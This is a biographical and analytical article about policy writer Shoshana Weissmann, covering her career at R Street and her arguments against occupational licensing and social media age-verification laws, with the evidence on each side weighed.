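# Shoshana Weissmann: Career and Policy Work

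## Career, roles at R Street and the "Senator Shoshana" persona

Shoshana Weissmann is an American policy writer and digital communications specialist who spent at least eight years at the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, D.C., that argues for free markets and limited, effective government. She joined in 2017 to run its digital media. She also wrote about policy, arguing against occupational licensing (laws that forbid paid work in an occupation without a government-issued licence) and against laws that would require websites and app stores to check their users' ages. She is known for those two campaigns and for her jokey online persona, @senatorshoshana. She has never been a senator, but the name comes from her wish to become one in her early teens.

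R Street is a nonprofit. R Street Institute's *Transitions*, a short notice of Weissmann's hiring, calls it "libertarian", while Acton Institute's *Shoshana Weissmann*, a speaker biography, calls it "free-market". R Street's head, Eli Lehrer, is a centre-right Republican who regards President Trump's attacks on institutions such as Harvard as a violation of democratic norms, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Eli Lehrer* (2025). So the institute is on the right but is not an arm of the Republican Party, and several of the bills Weissmann attacked had Republican sponsors.

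A think tank fellow writes about a set of policy areas. R Street publishes policy studies, explainers, op-eds and podcasts for the public, and letters, testimony and regulatory comments (written responses to a rule that an agency proposes) for people in government. The site menu on R Street Institute's *Executive Team Updates* lists all of these. Most of what Weissmann wrote there was shorter work aimed more at the public.

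### From the Young Republicans to Washington

Weissmann described how she got into politics in *Social Media Was Useful For Me, As An Ill, Nerdy Teenager*, an essay published on the technology blog Techdirt in June 2023. She was seriously ill at 13 and 14, spent a lot of time on the couch watching the news, and decided that she would become a US senator. Her father found the local Young Republicans club, where she made friends in their 20s and 30s who treated her like a younger sister. She kept up with them on social media through high school. Local elected officials and government staffers also added her on Facebook, and she found chances to intern through those contacts and others she made in person.

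She moved to Washington for college and graduated from George Washington University, according to an undated interview she gave the Conservative Book Club a few years later. The Org's *Shoshana Weissmann*, a profile on a site that compiles career data, gives the degree as a bachelor's in political science. After the 2012 election she and a friend, Elie Litvin, founded Network Red, a listing of right-of-centre jobs, internships and Washington events. They reasoned that young conservatives and employers with openings did not know where to find each other, much the same problem that Facebook had solved for her when she was about 15.

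In the interview, Weissmann also described going to a 2012 convention of the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, where she heard the law professor Randy Barnett speak on judicial engagement, the view that judges should make the government justify a restriction on liberty instead of presuming that the legislature had good reasons for it. Constitutional law had seemed incoherent to her until then. She read Barnett's *Restoring the Lost Constitution* twice and, by her account, began to put the Constitution first when she considered any policy, including policies she liked. Her later objections to age-verification laws reflect this approach, since they rely heavily on the First Amendment and would do so even if the technology worked.

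### Attacking Clinton from the left

Weissmann managed digital communications for one of her early employers, America Rising PAC, a political action committee that specialised in opposition research, or finding damaging material about the other side's candidates. R Street Institute's biography, *Shoshana Weissmann*, mentions that The New York Times highlighted her strategy there, but doesn't give the article's title or date. The article is almost certainly a mid-May 2015 report by the Times reporters Parker and Corasaniti, whom *Rat Bait* (2015), a blog post from that week, credits by surname. The full text survives in syndication in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *The right aims at liberal voters to hit Clinton*.

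Hillary Clinton was then the overwhelming favourite for the Democratic presidential nomination. America Rising wanted to hurt her with voters who would never follow a Republican group, so it put out posts for liberals to find and share. In them, America Rising attacked her ties to Wall Street and the Clinton Foundation, using pictures of cartoon characters and of Democrats the left admired, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren. The environmental campaigner Bill McKibben shared one with his 150,000 Twitter followers. It showed Homer Simpson's family rolling in cash, above a report that Clinton had attended a fundraiser with a lobbyist for the Keystone XL oil pipeline. The AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, shared another and took it down a few hours later as a mistake.

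The group also used paid targeting. When Clinton campaigned in Las Vegas, the group showed a video about foreign donations to the Clinton Foundation in the Facebook feeds of people in the area whom a voter file listed as liberal Democrats. The video got a little over 6,300 views.

Nobody involved expected to turn these people into Republicans. Colin Reed, America Rising's executive director, said the aim was to make the primary difficult for Clinton, much as Mitt Romney's Republican rivals had done to him in 2012. The head of American Crossroads, an allied group, hoped for weaker enthusiasm, followed by weaker fundraising and turnout. It is unclear whether any of this worked. The article's evidence is a handful of embarrassing shares, and Clinton's campaign responded by pointing to a poll that had her 46 points ahead of Bernie Sanders among very liberal voters.

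Weissmann's own role is hard to determine because the article never names her. It quotes Reed on the purpose and describes a strategy memo by Zac Moffatt of Targeted Victory, a political technology firm that had worked with the group. "Her strategy" in the R Street biography may therefore refer to the posts and how they spread, while the overall plan may have belonged to several people. The technique is clear, and it differs from what she later did under her own name. The America Rising posts spread because the people sharing them did not notice who had made them. One person who had been fooled called Republican tactics sleazy, but conceded that it was fair play if the facts were right.

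After America Rising, she became web producer at The Weekly Standard, a conservative magazine. She ran its social media, tried out new platforms, wrote for its blog and made gifs, memes and short videos. She told the Conservative Book Club that she had been reading the magazine for about a decade. She then became digital director at Opportunity Lives, a group that publicised positive stories and policy solutions. R Street's biography lists these jobs in order but without dates.

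### Two jobs at R Street

Weissmann joined R Street in June 2017, according to The Org. The hiring notice mentions only managing digital media, and a year later R Street Institute's *Between two jobs* (2018) still listed her as a "digital media specialist". By November 2018 she was digital media manager and a policy fellow, according to the episode notes on *Shoshana Weissmann*, a podcast's guest page. Acton's undated biography lists her as senior manager. The byline on the June 2023 essay lists her as digital director and policy fellow, and her last title as a writer was resident fellow for technology and innovation.

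Think tanks often separate policy writing from communications, but Weissmann did both at R Street. She managed the social media accounts, the email marketing and eventually the website, and, according to R Street Institute's *SMI Podcast*, also worked on graphics and video. In the same years, she wrote on policy for R Street and for newspapers including The Wall Street Journal and USA Today. At least one of her projects combined both kinds of work. She made a searchable database of transcripts from past Supreme Court confirmation hearings, which took some web publishing to build and is mainly useful to researchers.

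Her subjects changed over time. The early biographies list occupational licensing and "other issues". Later ones add social media regulation and Section 230, the 1996 US provision that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. The latest adds age verification and child identity theft. Because she ran social media accounts for a living, she had obvious reasons to take an interest in laws about who may open one. Her job also gave her a professional stake in the medium, which readers can fairly keep in mind, though it doesn't determine whether her arguments are sound.

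Outside R Street she held several posts of a kind that is usually unpaid or advisory. The July 2025 version of R Street Institute's *Shoshana Weissmann* listed the board of The Conservation Coalition and two working groups of the Federalist Society's Regulatory Transparency Project, one on state and local regulation and one on emerging technology. The July 2026 version keeps those and adds the boards of Young Voices, which promotes young commentators, and Responsive Law, which campaigns for easier access to legal help. The Org also lists, without dates, the advisory board of the White Coat Waste Project, a group opposed to government-funded animal experiments, and an associate fellowship at The Sloth Institute in Costa Rica.

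The working groups gave her opportunities to speak to lawyers, though her degree was not in law. The Federalist Society's page on her lists a panel reviewing the Supreme Court's 2019–20 term, a talk on Section 230 to law students at Stetson University and a June 2022 discussion of licensing that featured Utah Governor Spencer Cox.

She left R Street between July 2025, when the institute's biography described her work in the present tense, and July 2026, when it called her a former director. No dated source names a new job. Several other online biographies, including the Federalist Society's, still list the R Street job as current.

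### "Senator Shoshana"

The persona mostly mixes regulatory policy with unrelated subjects. For years her official R Street biography ended by saying that she had a stuffed sloth named James Madisloth, a pun on James Madison, the principal drafter of the US Constitution. It also said that she enjoyed the Snapchat hot dog, a dancing cartoon sausage that the app could add to a video. By July 2026 the page no longer mentioned the sloth, but it still mentioned the hot dog.

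The same mixture brought her to different audiences. In July 2018 the Leadership Institute, which trains conservative activists, made her the first guest in an interview series and asked about her career and about sloths. A year later she appeared on a podcast from Barstool Sports, a sports and comedy company. R Street Institute's *Hard Factor 7/18* (2019) gives the episode's title, which calls her a "Hilarious Lady 'Senator'" and mentions her views on legalising marijuana. The episode also covered regulations and living in Washington. An undated invitation, R Street Institute's *Young Republicans Host Shoshana Weissmann*, calls her a "conservative social media personality" as well as a digital media specialist, which suggests the persona was part of the reason for inviting her.

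The persona's humor would suit someone whose main subject was licensing rules, which few people read about for pleasure, because a joke gives strangers a reason to keep reading. Nobody seems to have measured how many did, or how many changed their minds. Judging by her bookings, the persona probably did get her invitations.

### What she took from her own teens

In the 2023 essay, Weissmann uses her own story to argue against laws that restrict minors on social media. Proposals at the time ranged from limits on teenagers' accounts to outright bans, and she complained that the debate had left out teenagers who benefited from being online.

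Part of her case is about health. Doctors had dismissed her symptoms for a long time, and even after some were diagnosed, others went unexplained. On a message board, she found someone who described the same problem and gave a diagnosis. She then found a well-reviewed specialist, who recognised the condition at once, and treatment helped a great deal. Many of the bills would count such a board as social media, so a ban would have kept her off it. A parental consent requirement (a rule that minors need a parent or guardian's approval to use a service) could have let her on, but she objects that it would tie her identity and her parent's to a forum about an illness, when data breaches are so common. She thinks that might have made her hesitate to ask for help.

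Weissmann writes that many of the laws and bills would stop people who are not already a minor's friends from finding the minor in search results or sending them messages, even with a parent's consent. The officials who added her on Facebook were not already her friends. Neither were a talk radio host, who became a lasting friend, and a model from the television show *Project Runway*, who talked with her on MySpace when she was learning about fashion and sewing.

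Weissmann says that her experience is an anecdote, not comprehensive data. It is also hard to say how much of her career she owes to social media, because her father found the Young Republicans for her offline and she met people at events as well as on Facebook. Her father also took her side against the doctors, so a parental consent rule alone would probably not have kept her offline. Such a rule would most hurt teenagers whose parents would refuse. The essay offers them little, because Weissmann accepts that some parents may rightly ban their own children from social media. She objects to the government making that choice for all parents.

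Her story is most persuasive against the restriction on strangers, which is also the point a supporter of these laws would dispute most. When she was 15, an adult official contacted her over Facebook, and this was a step towards an internship, but the restriction exists to prevent cases where similar contact is harmful. A rule that considers only whether two people are already friends will block both kinds of contact, so judging it requires some idea of how common each is. Her essay is good evidence that harmless contact happens and can matter a lot to a sick teenager with unusual interests, but it doesn't show how often harmful contact happens.

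## The case against occupational licensing rules

Before she turned to social media laws, Weissmann wrote mostly about occupational licensing. States do most American licensing, usually through a board for each occupation.

New Jersey Legislature's *Pet Groomers Licensing Act* (2018), a bill, would have created a licensing board of three groomers, two vets, three members of the public and one state official. Applicants would have had to be at least 18 and "of good moral character", and to pass a written and practical exam. A licence would have cost $75 for two years and $50 to renew, with continuing education also required. Only licensed groomers could have groomed pets, with exceptions for students, supervised trainees and people preparing an animal for a show. A business that used unlicensed groomers could have lost its own registration.

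Other licences require much more. Weissmann and C. Jarrett Dieterle, her colleague and most frequent co-author on licensing, wrote in the R Street Institute op-ed *When helping people eat healthier is against the law* that a dietitian in Florida needed a bachelor's degree in dietetics, 900 hours of supervised practice, an exam and over $300 in fees. They gave the example of Heather Kokesch Del Castillo, an unlicensed health coach who moved to Florida when the Air Force transferred her husband. State officials sent an undercover client to ask her for diet advice and then fined her $750. She closed her business and sued.

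About 5% of American jobs required a licence in the 1950s. By 2015 more than a quarter of workers needed one, according to an Obama administration report cited by Tuccille (2025) in *28 States Now Recognize Occupational Licenses From Elsewhere*. RealClearPolicy's *The Best Job-market Fix You've Never Heard Of* (2021) puts the share at nearly 30%.

### Weissmann's argument

Weissmann's argument starts with people trying to enter a licensed occupation. They have to pay fees, wait and often complete schooling before they can earn anything from the licence, and people without savings can't wait that long. In a 2020 article quoted in *Reclaiming the American Dream*, a set of labour policy proposals, she and Dieterle concluded that "millions of would-be workers are locked out of the workforce". That is probably too strong, and "locked out of an occupation" would be easier to defend, because someone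 who can't afford to become a cosmetologist can often find other work, though at lower pay.

If fewer people may do a job, those who can do it face less competition and can charge customers more. Weissmann made this point cautiously in MarketWatch's *The best job-market fix you've never heard of*, saying that services "can become more expensive". She was blunter in Reason's *The 7 Most Insane Licensing Proposals of 2019 (So Far)* (2019), where she treated higher prices and lost jobs as things "we know" and asked whether states were really willing to fine or jail people for unlicensed interior design.

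She also had an explanation for why such rules last. Existing licence holders gain from keeping newcomers out, and they often sit on the boards that judge applicants. In the Florida op-ed, she and Dieterle accused dietitians who opposed a reform bill of protecting their turf. The pair also wrote about dietitians in The Wall Street Journal on 31 January 2018, under the title *Why Do You Need a College Degree to Give Diet Advice?*

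One of the best arguments against licensing rules is that the training they require doesn't match the danger of the work. *The Licensing Logjam*, an R Street Institute study published in National Affairs, cites the Institute for Justice, a law firm that sues over licensing rules, which counted an average of 386 days of training for cosmetologists and 34 for emergency medical technicians. Weissmann was still making such comparisons in March 2025, when, according to R Street's listing, she published a piece on cosmetology students who practise haircuts more than medical students practise lumbar punctures.

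### Dog groomers in New Jersey

The grooming bill was named Bijou's Law for a dog who died after what his owner, Rosemary Marchetto, called a routine grooming, according to WHYY's *New Jersey considers licensing pet groomers*. It got more attention in 2018, when local reporters investigated deaths and injuries after grooming at PetSmart, a national chain. MarketWatch describes dozens of deaths at stores around the state over a decade. Heritage Foundation's *New Jersey Flirts With Requiring Dog Groomers to Obtain a License* dismisses the bill as an opportunistic use of a dog's death, and predicts that a state board would raise grooming prices and benefit established groomers by weakening competition.

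In R Street Institute's *Licensing pet groomers won't help pets. It will hurt low-income groomers* (2018), Weissmann opposed licensing for pet groomers. She argued that PetSmart already trained its groomers and could easily get them licensed, so the burden would fall on small businesses, teenagers earning extra money and people who had groomed for years but couldn't afford training. She wanted officials to prosecute cruelty under existing law and, if that wasn't enough, to add inspections and a way to report injuries. If legislators insisted on a licence, she wanted them to replace the vague "good moral character" test with a list of relevant offences, such as animal abuse.

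Her point about PetSmart is a good one, because if trained groomers at a large chain were hurting dogs, it isn't obvious that an exam would have stopped them. Her point about cost seems weaker, since the bill had a $75 fee and an exam but no compulsory course. Requiring grooming businesses to show proof of liability insurance or a letter of credit might have been a bigger burden for someone working alone. She was right about teenagers, who could have worked only under a licensed groomer while training for the exam.

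The bill also included much of what Weissmann proposed instead of licensing. It would have required businesses to report any injury within ten days, meet standards for cages, lighting and cleanliness, and get the pet owner's written consent before using a heated drying cage. Legislators could have passed all of these rules without licensing groomers, so her disagreement with the sponsors was over whether each groomer should have to pass an exam.

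In a later interview for Reason's *Unlicensed Dog Grooming Alarms Local News Reporter*, she argued that if a groomer harms a dog, either the dog already had a problem or the groomer is "out to hurt dogs". This leaves out carelessness and ignorance, which an exam is supposed to reduce and which she had acknowledged in her 2018 op-ed. She advised owners to ask friends, read reviews and look for voluntary certification.

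The Assembly had passed the bill 68–5 two weeks before her op-ed, but it died in a Senate committee, according to LegiScan's *NJ A3044* (2018). BillTrack50's *NJ S264* (2024) records that a later version died on 12 January 2026. A senator introduced another the next day, which LegiPlex's *New Jersey Senate Bill S387* (2026) describes as putting the state's veterinary board in charge of the exam. That would at least weaken the complaint that groomers would be choosing their own competitors.

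### Moving to another state

Because each state issues its own licences, a qualified worker who moves to another state may have to qualify again. Weissmann often used military spouses as her example, since they move frequently. *Reclaiming the American Dream* cites her Wall Street Journal article with Dieterle for the claim that nearly 75% of "these spouses" must get a new licence each time they move. The figure presumably covers only spouses in licensed occupations, as most workers don't need a licence.

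She and Dieterle wrote about universal recognition as a remedy, under which a state accepts licences from other states. Arizona was an early adopter. In an early 2020 Washington Examiner article, they listed nine more states with bills under consideration, including California, Ohio and Virginia. The American Institute for Economic Research's *Emancipate the Workers, State by State* (2020) quotes the article.

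By 2025, 28 states had some form of universal licence recognition, according to an Archbridge Institute index that Tuccille reports. Some states accept an outside licence only if its requirements are "substantially equivalent" to their own, and others require the worker to become a resident first. Archbridge Institute's *Universal recognition best practices* describes another loophole: many of the laws exempt occupations that a different chapter of the state code regulates, commonly those of teachers, lawyers and paramedics.

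Recent evidence suggests that recognition helps, at least for doctors. In *Does Universal Occupational Licensing Recognition Improve Patient Access?*, Oh and Kleiner (2025) used a federal health survey to study what changed after states adopted universal recognition. The share of people with a personal doctor or other regular provider rose by 6.0 percentage points, and the share of working-age people with medical cost problems fell by 1.5 points. They found no such improvement in states that required residency, which suggests that most of the benefit came from doctors treating patients across state lines rather than relocating.

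Six points is a lot for one licensing rule. The exact number is somewhat uncertain, because many states adopted recognition during or just after the pandemic, when access to doctors was changing for other reasons. The study also doesn't support abolishing medical licences, since every doctor in it was still licensed somewhere.

### Losing a licence over student debt

Weissmann's most detailed work on licensing is the policy study *How States Use Occupational Licensing to Punish Student Loan Defaults* (Dieterle, Weissmann and Watson, 2018). It found 18 states with laws that let them suspend or revoke the licences of people who had defaulted on student loans. The US Department of Education had recommended the idea in a 1990 handbook. The laws applied to a type of federally guaranteed loan that ended in 2010 but still made up about 30% of student borrowing.

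Nobody knew how often states used these laws, because many boards didn't publish figures. The New York Times had found at least 8,700 cases of people who lost a licence or came close. Tennessee's loan agency estimated 4,200 revocations between 2009 and 2015, while officials in several other states said they never used their laws.

The main objection is that a nurse who can't work as a nurse will find it harder to repay a loan, and the state can't take a share of wages she isn't earning. The study's example is Shannon Otto, a Tennessee nurse who stopped work because of epileptic seizures, fell behind on her loans and lost her licence. She tried to return to nursing once her seizures were under control but couldn't.

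Dieterle and colleagues include the best evidence against their own argument. Louisiana's nursing board refused to renew the licences of 87 nurses in default, and 84 of them (97%) then repaid and got their licences back, which is hard to reconcile with calling the policy "self-defeating". They reply that people may have repaid by borrowing more or by going without necessities, and describe a Texas teacher who put his loan payments ahead of his rent and was evicted. One case can't show how common this was. But the Louisiana figure doesn't show how many of the nurses would have repaid if the board had left their licences alone and the state had taken part of their wages instead.

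In the study, Dieterle and colleagues also raised an objection that doesn't depend on repayment rates. States justify licences as protection for the public, but falling behind on a loan has no bearing on whether someone is a safe nurse. They thought this might make the laws unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court held in 1957 that a licensing requirement must have a rational connection to a person's fitness for the work. A constitutional challenge was far from certain to succeed, since a Maryland court had already rejected a similar argument from a dentist with unpaid taxes.

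They recommended repeal and wanted boards to publish their figures in the meantime. They also pointed to a bill from Senators Marco Rubio and Elizabeth Warren that would have tied federal education money to repeal. Montana, New Jersey, North Dakota and Washington had already repealed their laws. Mississippi followed in 2019 (Rice, 2019, *Occupational licenses can no longer be revoked for defaulting on student loans*), and Texas ended the practice for most workers (Texas Tribune, *Most Texas workers will no longer lose their occupational license*).

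### The defence of licensing, and the evidence

Few people defend taking licences away over debt as a way to protect the public, but the case for licensing itself is much stronger. Brookings' *Eliminating the anti-competitive effects of occupational licensing* criticises many current rules but accepts that states should regulate when the danger is acute and customers can't tell good practitioners from bad ones. For example, a patient can't judge a surgeon before an operation and may find out too late that the surgeon is bad.

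Dietitians apply this to their own work. In the trade magazine Today's Dietitian, Tuma, who defends licensing, complains that in most states anyone can call themselves a nutritionist. Tuma thinks people should need a licence to treat a medical condition with diet, but not to give general advice on eating.

The Florida bill that Weissmann and Dieterle supported, which the legislature didn't pass, would have dealt with half of this. It would have let anyone give nutrition advice as long as they didn't claim to be a licensed dietitian or nutritionist. Under this rule, called title protection, customers would still have known who had the qualification. But the exemption, as the op-ed quotes it, covered any "advice concerning nutrition", which doesn't distinguish a gym client who wants to lose weight from a patient with kidney disease.

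Studies of pay mostly fit Weissmann's account. In *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations*, Hartley and Kleiner (2026) compiled surveys from 44 countries and found that licensed workers earn 6 to 19% more than comparable unlicensed ones. Scarcity would produce such a gap, but so would differences in skill that the surveys didn't measure, so the gap alone can't settle the argument.

In *The Industry Costs and Benefits of Occupational Licensing* (2026), Plemmons, Deyo and Rhine used consumer ratings to compare quality and found that stricter requirements were not generally associated with higher ratings, and were sometimes associated with lower ones. They also found that licensed industries had less self-employment and more employees per business. Weissmann predicted this pattern for dog grooming, where she expected PetSmart to cope and small groomers to struggle.

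Ratings are a reasonable test of a haircut but a poor test of rare disasters. A groomer who kills one dog in ten thousand visits could still have an excellent score, and such deaths led to the New Jersey bill. This study is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that licences improve ordinary service than against the claim that they prevent serious harm.

The evidence on employment and prices is older. Morris Kleiner, who also co-wrote the studies of doctors and of 44 countries, reviewed the economics literature in *Reforming Occupational Licensing Policies* (2016) and concluded that licensing's effects on jobs and prices leave society worse off, with little improvement in quality or safety. Miron (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, likewise finds no support for the idea that licensing keeps out bad providers.

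A lot of this research comes from one economist and his co-authors, and the Institute for Humane Studies, which promotes classical liberal ideas, paid for the ratings study. More work from other researchers would be useful, but this is no reason to dismiss the results. Kleiner's first proposal, that states should weigh costs against benefits before they license another occupation, was milder than much of Weissmann's rhetoric. By that standard, her case is strong for hair braiders and florists, fairly strong for dog groomers, and much weaker for anyone who treats the sick.

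### Reform and credit

Weissmann pointed out signs of growing political support for licensing reform. When Joe Biden criticised licensing rules on the campaign trail, she called it "a big win" in Real Clear Politics' *Biden Echoes Libertarians' Call on Occupational Licensing* (2019), because most of the interest until then had been on the right. In November 2021 she wrote that licensing reform was "having its moment", a phrase that Reason's *It's Becoming Easier to Get Permission to Work, But Not by Enough* (2022) repeated.

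Nobody appears to have credited her with the passage of any particular law. Reporters and fellow advocates quoted her as an expert, but that doesn't show that legislators also found her useful. Many others pushed for licensing reform, including the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations. The four early repeals of student debt rules came before her study. In Texas, according to the study, legislators from both parties called for repeal after a Texas Tribune investigation.

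## The case against age verification for social media

Weissmann's main work on technology is a series of articles against laws that make social media companies check their users' ages. The R Street Institute's *The Fundamental Problems with Social Media Age-Verification Legislation* indexes the series. She began the series in May 2023, soon after Utah and Arkansas passed such laws and senators proposed a national one.

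The two main ways to check a user's age are age verification, which establishes it from evidence such as a government identity document, and age estimation, which infers a likely age from signals such as a face scan. Weissmann thinks verification invades privacy and estimation makes too many mistakes, so she wants legislators to require neither until the technology improves.

Muffett (2024), a security engineer, reposted the index, which lists ten parts. Four are about the technology and data security, four about free speech and what governments could do with the system, and two about how legislators drafted the bills. Weissmann wrote the part on virtual private networks with a co-author. She later added an article on child identity theft with Maureen Flatley (July 2024), one on app stores with Josh Withrow (January 2025) and one on identity documents and face scans (May 2025).

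Utah's law requires platforms to verify ages and users under 18 to have parental consent, as The Daily Beast's *Social Media Age Requirements Are Anti-Free Speech* describes. The proposed federal Protecting Kids on Social Media Act would have barred children under 13 from opening accounts and required parental consent for teenagers. Reason's *These Senators Want the Federal Government To Verify Your Age Online* reports that it would also have set up a government-run pilot programme to verify ages. Platforms can't tell who is a minor without checking everyone, so all of these rules affect adults too.

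### A 14-year-old signs up

If a social media site asks for a government identity document, a 14-year-old probably can't provide one, even if her mother consents to the account. In the May 2025 R Street Institute article *Most children don’t have IDs, and age-estimation technology errs by years*, Weissmann points out that Washington, D.C., doesn't issue its non-driver card to anyone under 15. The minimum age is 14 in New Jersey and Massachusetts.

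She also cites the Congressional Research Service for the share of teenagers with a driver's licence. One of her figures is wrong.

| Age | Weissmann's figure | Federal Highway Administration, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 16 | just over 1% (ages 14 and 15) | 1.4% |
| 16 | 2% | 25.2% |
| 17 | 43% | 44.1% |
| 18 | 60% | 60.3% |

The official rates come from the Federal Highway Administration's *Distribution of Licensed Drivers* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's own *Challenges with Identifying Minors Online* put the share of 16-year-olds with a licence at about 25% for 2020, so someone probably dropped a digit. Her point still holds, since about three-quarters of 16-year-olds have no licence.

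She also warns that the laws could shut out "millions of adults". The highway figures imply that a little over 4 million Americans aged 18 to 20 have no driver's licence, so her figure of millions is possible. But some of these people have a passport or a state identity card, and she concedes that CRS found no data on the cards.

If the girl has no document, the site might scan her face. Weissmann relies on tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By her account, software from the British company Yoti was the most accurate, with an average error of 1.0 years, compared with 3.1 for other products. She also reports that Yoti's software placed 57% of people aged 13 to 16 in that age range.

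At that rate, the software would place 570 of 1,000 teenagers aged 13 to 16 in the right range and 430 outside it. Weissmann calls this only somewhat better than flipping a coin, but the comparison is unfair because there are more than two age groups to choose from. It matters more which wrong ages the 430 are given, and the true positive rate doesn't show that. The federal bill would have kept out a girl estimated to be 12, let her in without her mother's consent if she was estimated to be 18, and treated her correctly if she was estimated to be 17.

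Her two Yoti figures are also hard to reconcile. If 1,000 teenagers are spread evenly over four years of age, a one-year error would place about 250 of them outside that range, well short of 430. Perhaps the software did worse on this age group than on others, or the two figures come from different sets of photographs.

Weissmann misreads another part of the NIST work. She quotes its researchers as having no evidence yet that a "classifier" beats a "regression-like estimator", and explains that a classifier tries to pinpoint an exact age. She has the terms reversed. A regression produces a number, such as 15.3 years, while a classifier picks a category, such as over or under 18. The researchers were comparing two designs for the same job, and their remark doesn't show that either is inaccurate.

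The Age Verification Providers Association, the trade body for companies that sell these checks, replied within days in *Setting the Record Straight on Age Assurance* (2025). It said the best products were over 98% accurate at telling whether someone is above or below a threshold such as 13, 16 or 18. It recommends a buffer, so a site that must keep out under-18s can admit anyone who looks over 21 and ask everyone else for further proof.

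A buffer works well for a 40-year-old, but the people who need a further check are mostly minors and adults aged 18 to 20. Adults of that age are also the most likely to lack a licence, and Weissmann had predicted that 19- and 20-year-olds would have this trouble. The 98% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing whom the companies tested, because almost any product would score well on a sample with few people near the threshold.

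Age estimation systems don't work equally well for everyone. NIST's first round covered six estimators, and Sun Journal, a newspaper in Maine, reported that "for the most part, these systems have worked". But Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained figures on a system the UK government had considered for asylum seekers. The system's average error for girls under 18 from sub-Saharan Africa was 4.6 years, enough to classify a 14-year-old as an adult.

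A Social Security number is another option, but the card has no photograph, so the girl could type in someone else's. *Identifying Minors Online* (Cho, 2024), a Congressional Research Service report, raises the same general problem of how a company can confirm that people are who they claim to be. The girl could also easily borrow a parent's document. In *The technology to verify your age without violating your privacy*, the first part of the R Street Institute series, Weissmann notes that Bart Simpson and Eric Cartman of *South Park* could both recite a parent's credit card number. The trade body prefers sources such as school databases, mobile phone records and digital wallets. These would help many teenagers, though a phone contract is often in a parent's name.

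### The mother's turn

The mother now has to show that she is an adult and that this is her daughter. This is Weissmann's most persuasive point, because better cameras won't solve the problem. A shared surname proves little, and many families don't have one. About 4% of children live with neither parent. A birth certificate names the parents but has no photograph, so it can't show that the girl at the keyboard is the child it names.

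Legislators can avoid the problem by setting a looser requirement. The federal App Store Accountability Act, for example, would accept any adult whose account is linked to the minor's. Weissmann grants that this is easier for everyone, but a friend's older brother could then give consent. She also credits the Utah, Arkansas and federal texts with covering guardians as well as parents in R Street Institute's *Remaining considerations*.

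### What happens to the documents

By now the company, or a contractor, has handled the mother's identity document and perhaps a scan of her daughter's face. The federal bill would have let platforms use such data only as needed to prove they had checked. In R Street Institute's *Age-verification legislation discourages data minimization, even when legislators don’t intend that*, Weissmann argues that this exception defeats the purpose of the limit, because a company that faces penalties if it can't prove compliance will keep the data.

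Supporters reply that platforms never need to see users' documents. The Institute for Family Studies' *How to Get Age Verification Right* proposes that an independent company check the user's age and give the platform only the result. The proposal is modeled on a "zero-knowledge proof", a cryptographic method of proving a fact without revealing the data behind it. According to the trade body, France goes further by requiring pornography sites to use a "double-blind" check.

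Having an independent company check ages largely addresses the fear that Facebook will hold everyone's passport. It protects less well against hackers, because the company still has to look at the document, and some of the known failures happened at such companies. In R Street Institute's *25 percent of kids will face identity theft before turning 18*, Weissmann and Flatley describe a firm that checked ages for large social media companies and left login credentials exposed for over a year. Anyone who found them could have reached users' identity documents.

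In 2025 a hack of another contractor exposed about 70,000 government IDs, according to NetChoice, a technology trade group that sues to block these laws. NetChoice also cites the leak of 13,000 selfies and photo IDs from Tea, an app where women compare notes on men. *The Internet Wants to Check Your I.D* reports Weissmann's comment that online age checks can seem, on the surface, like a liquor store asking for identification. It then cites the Tea leak as evidence that any age check that stores users' data puts their privacy at risk. Tea was checking that its users were women, though, so its leak shows the danger of storing identity documents for any reason. A law that required prompt deletion and let companies prove compliance through an outside audit would remove much of this danger if companies obeyed it.

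The figure in the title of the identity theft article comes from the credit bureau Experian. NetChoice cites a much lower figure, 1 child in 8, from the research firm Javelin. Neither figure measures theft caused by age checks, and Weissmann and Flatley acknowledge that about a third of child victims know the thief.

### Getting round the check

The girl could also avoid all of this with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes her traffic appear to come from somewhere else. For R Street Institute's *Age-verification laws don't exempt VPN traffic*, Weissmann and her co-author interviewed people who detect VPNs professionally. One service claimed to catch 99% of them. Alex Stamos, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, thought a platform could easily block about 90%. The VPNs that are hardest to detect run through ordinary home connections.

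They conclude that even a 1% failure rate could mean millions of violations a day. That estimate is too high for a state law. At that rate, a platform would need 100 million VPN users to miss a million, and only minors who live in the state would count. Utah has roughly a million residents under 18. The more serious problem is that a platform can't tell which VPN users are from Utah, so a cautious one might check or block all of them.

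They were right that people would use VPNs. *Toward a Federal Framework for Online Age Assurance* (Mehta, 2026) reports that downloads of some VPN services rose by more than 1,000% when the UK began enforcing its own age checks in July 2025. A 14-year-old in Australia, which restricted social media by age in 2025, told The Guardian that evasion was "so much easier than we could have expected" (Reason, 2026).

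But age checks can still have an effect even if some people evade them. Reason describes a study of internet searches after American states imposed age checks on pornography. Searches for Pornhub, which complied, fell, while searches for VPNs and for a large site that didn't comply rose. The researchers still thought that total use of pornography had probably gone down. The effect on social media could be smaller, because teenagers may try harder to reach their friends than to reach any one website. *Age Assurance Online* (2026), from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, points out that teenagers have less reason to evade a check that only switches on safer settings than one that locks them out.

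### The harms behind the laws

Weissmann devotes far more of the series to the harm these laws could do than to the harm they are meant to prevent. A California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysis gives some of the evidence that persuades legislators. Nearly 6 in 10 adolescent girls in one survey had received unwanted advances from strangers on social media, and a third or more of girls aged 11 to 15 felt "addicted" to certain platforms. Weissmann's June 2023 essay defended contact between teenagers and adults they don't know, but the first figure shows that unwanted advances from strangers are common, even if most contact is harmless.

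The evidence on mental health is less clear. Alajaji (2026), writing for a digital rights group that opposes these laws, reports in *The Science is Not Settled* that independent researchers have repeatedly found it mixed. Weissmann quotes the American Psychological Association making a similar point. Someone who accepts this could still want to limit messages from strangers, but a platform could do that by default for every account without asking anyone's age.

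In the R Street Institute's *Age-verification legislation doesn’t do what legislators say it will*, Weissmann tests the federal bill against its sponsors' aims. Senator Tom Cotton had complained of explicit content and others of addictive video feeds, yet the bill exempted anyone who watched without logging in, so children could have kept watching that way. She acknowledges that the sponsors may have left this gap on purpose, to avoid making anonymous visitors identify themselves. She also claims that these bills "eliminate" parental choice, which is true of outright bans but not of consent rules, which leave the decision to parents but require some effort from them.

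### Free speech

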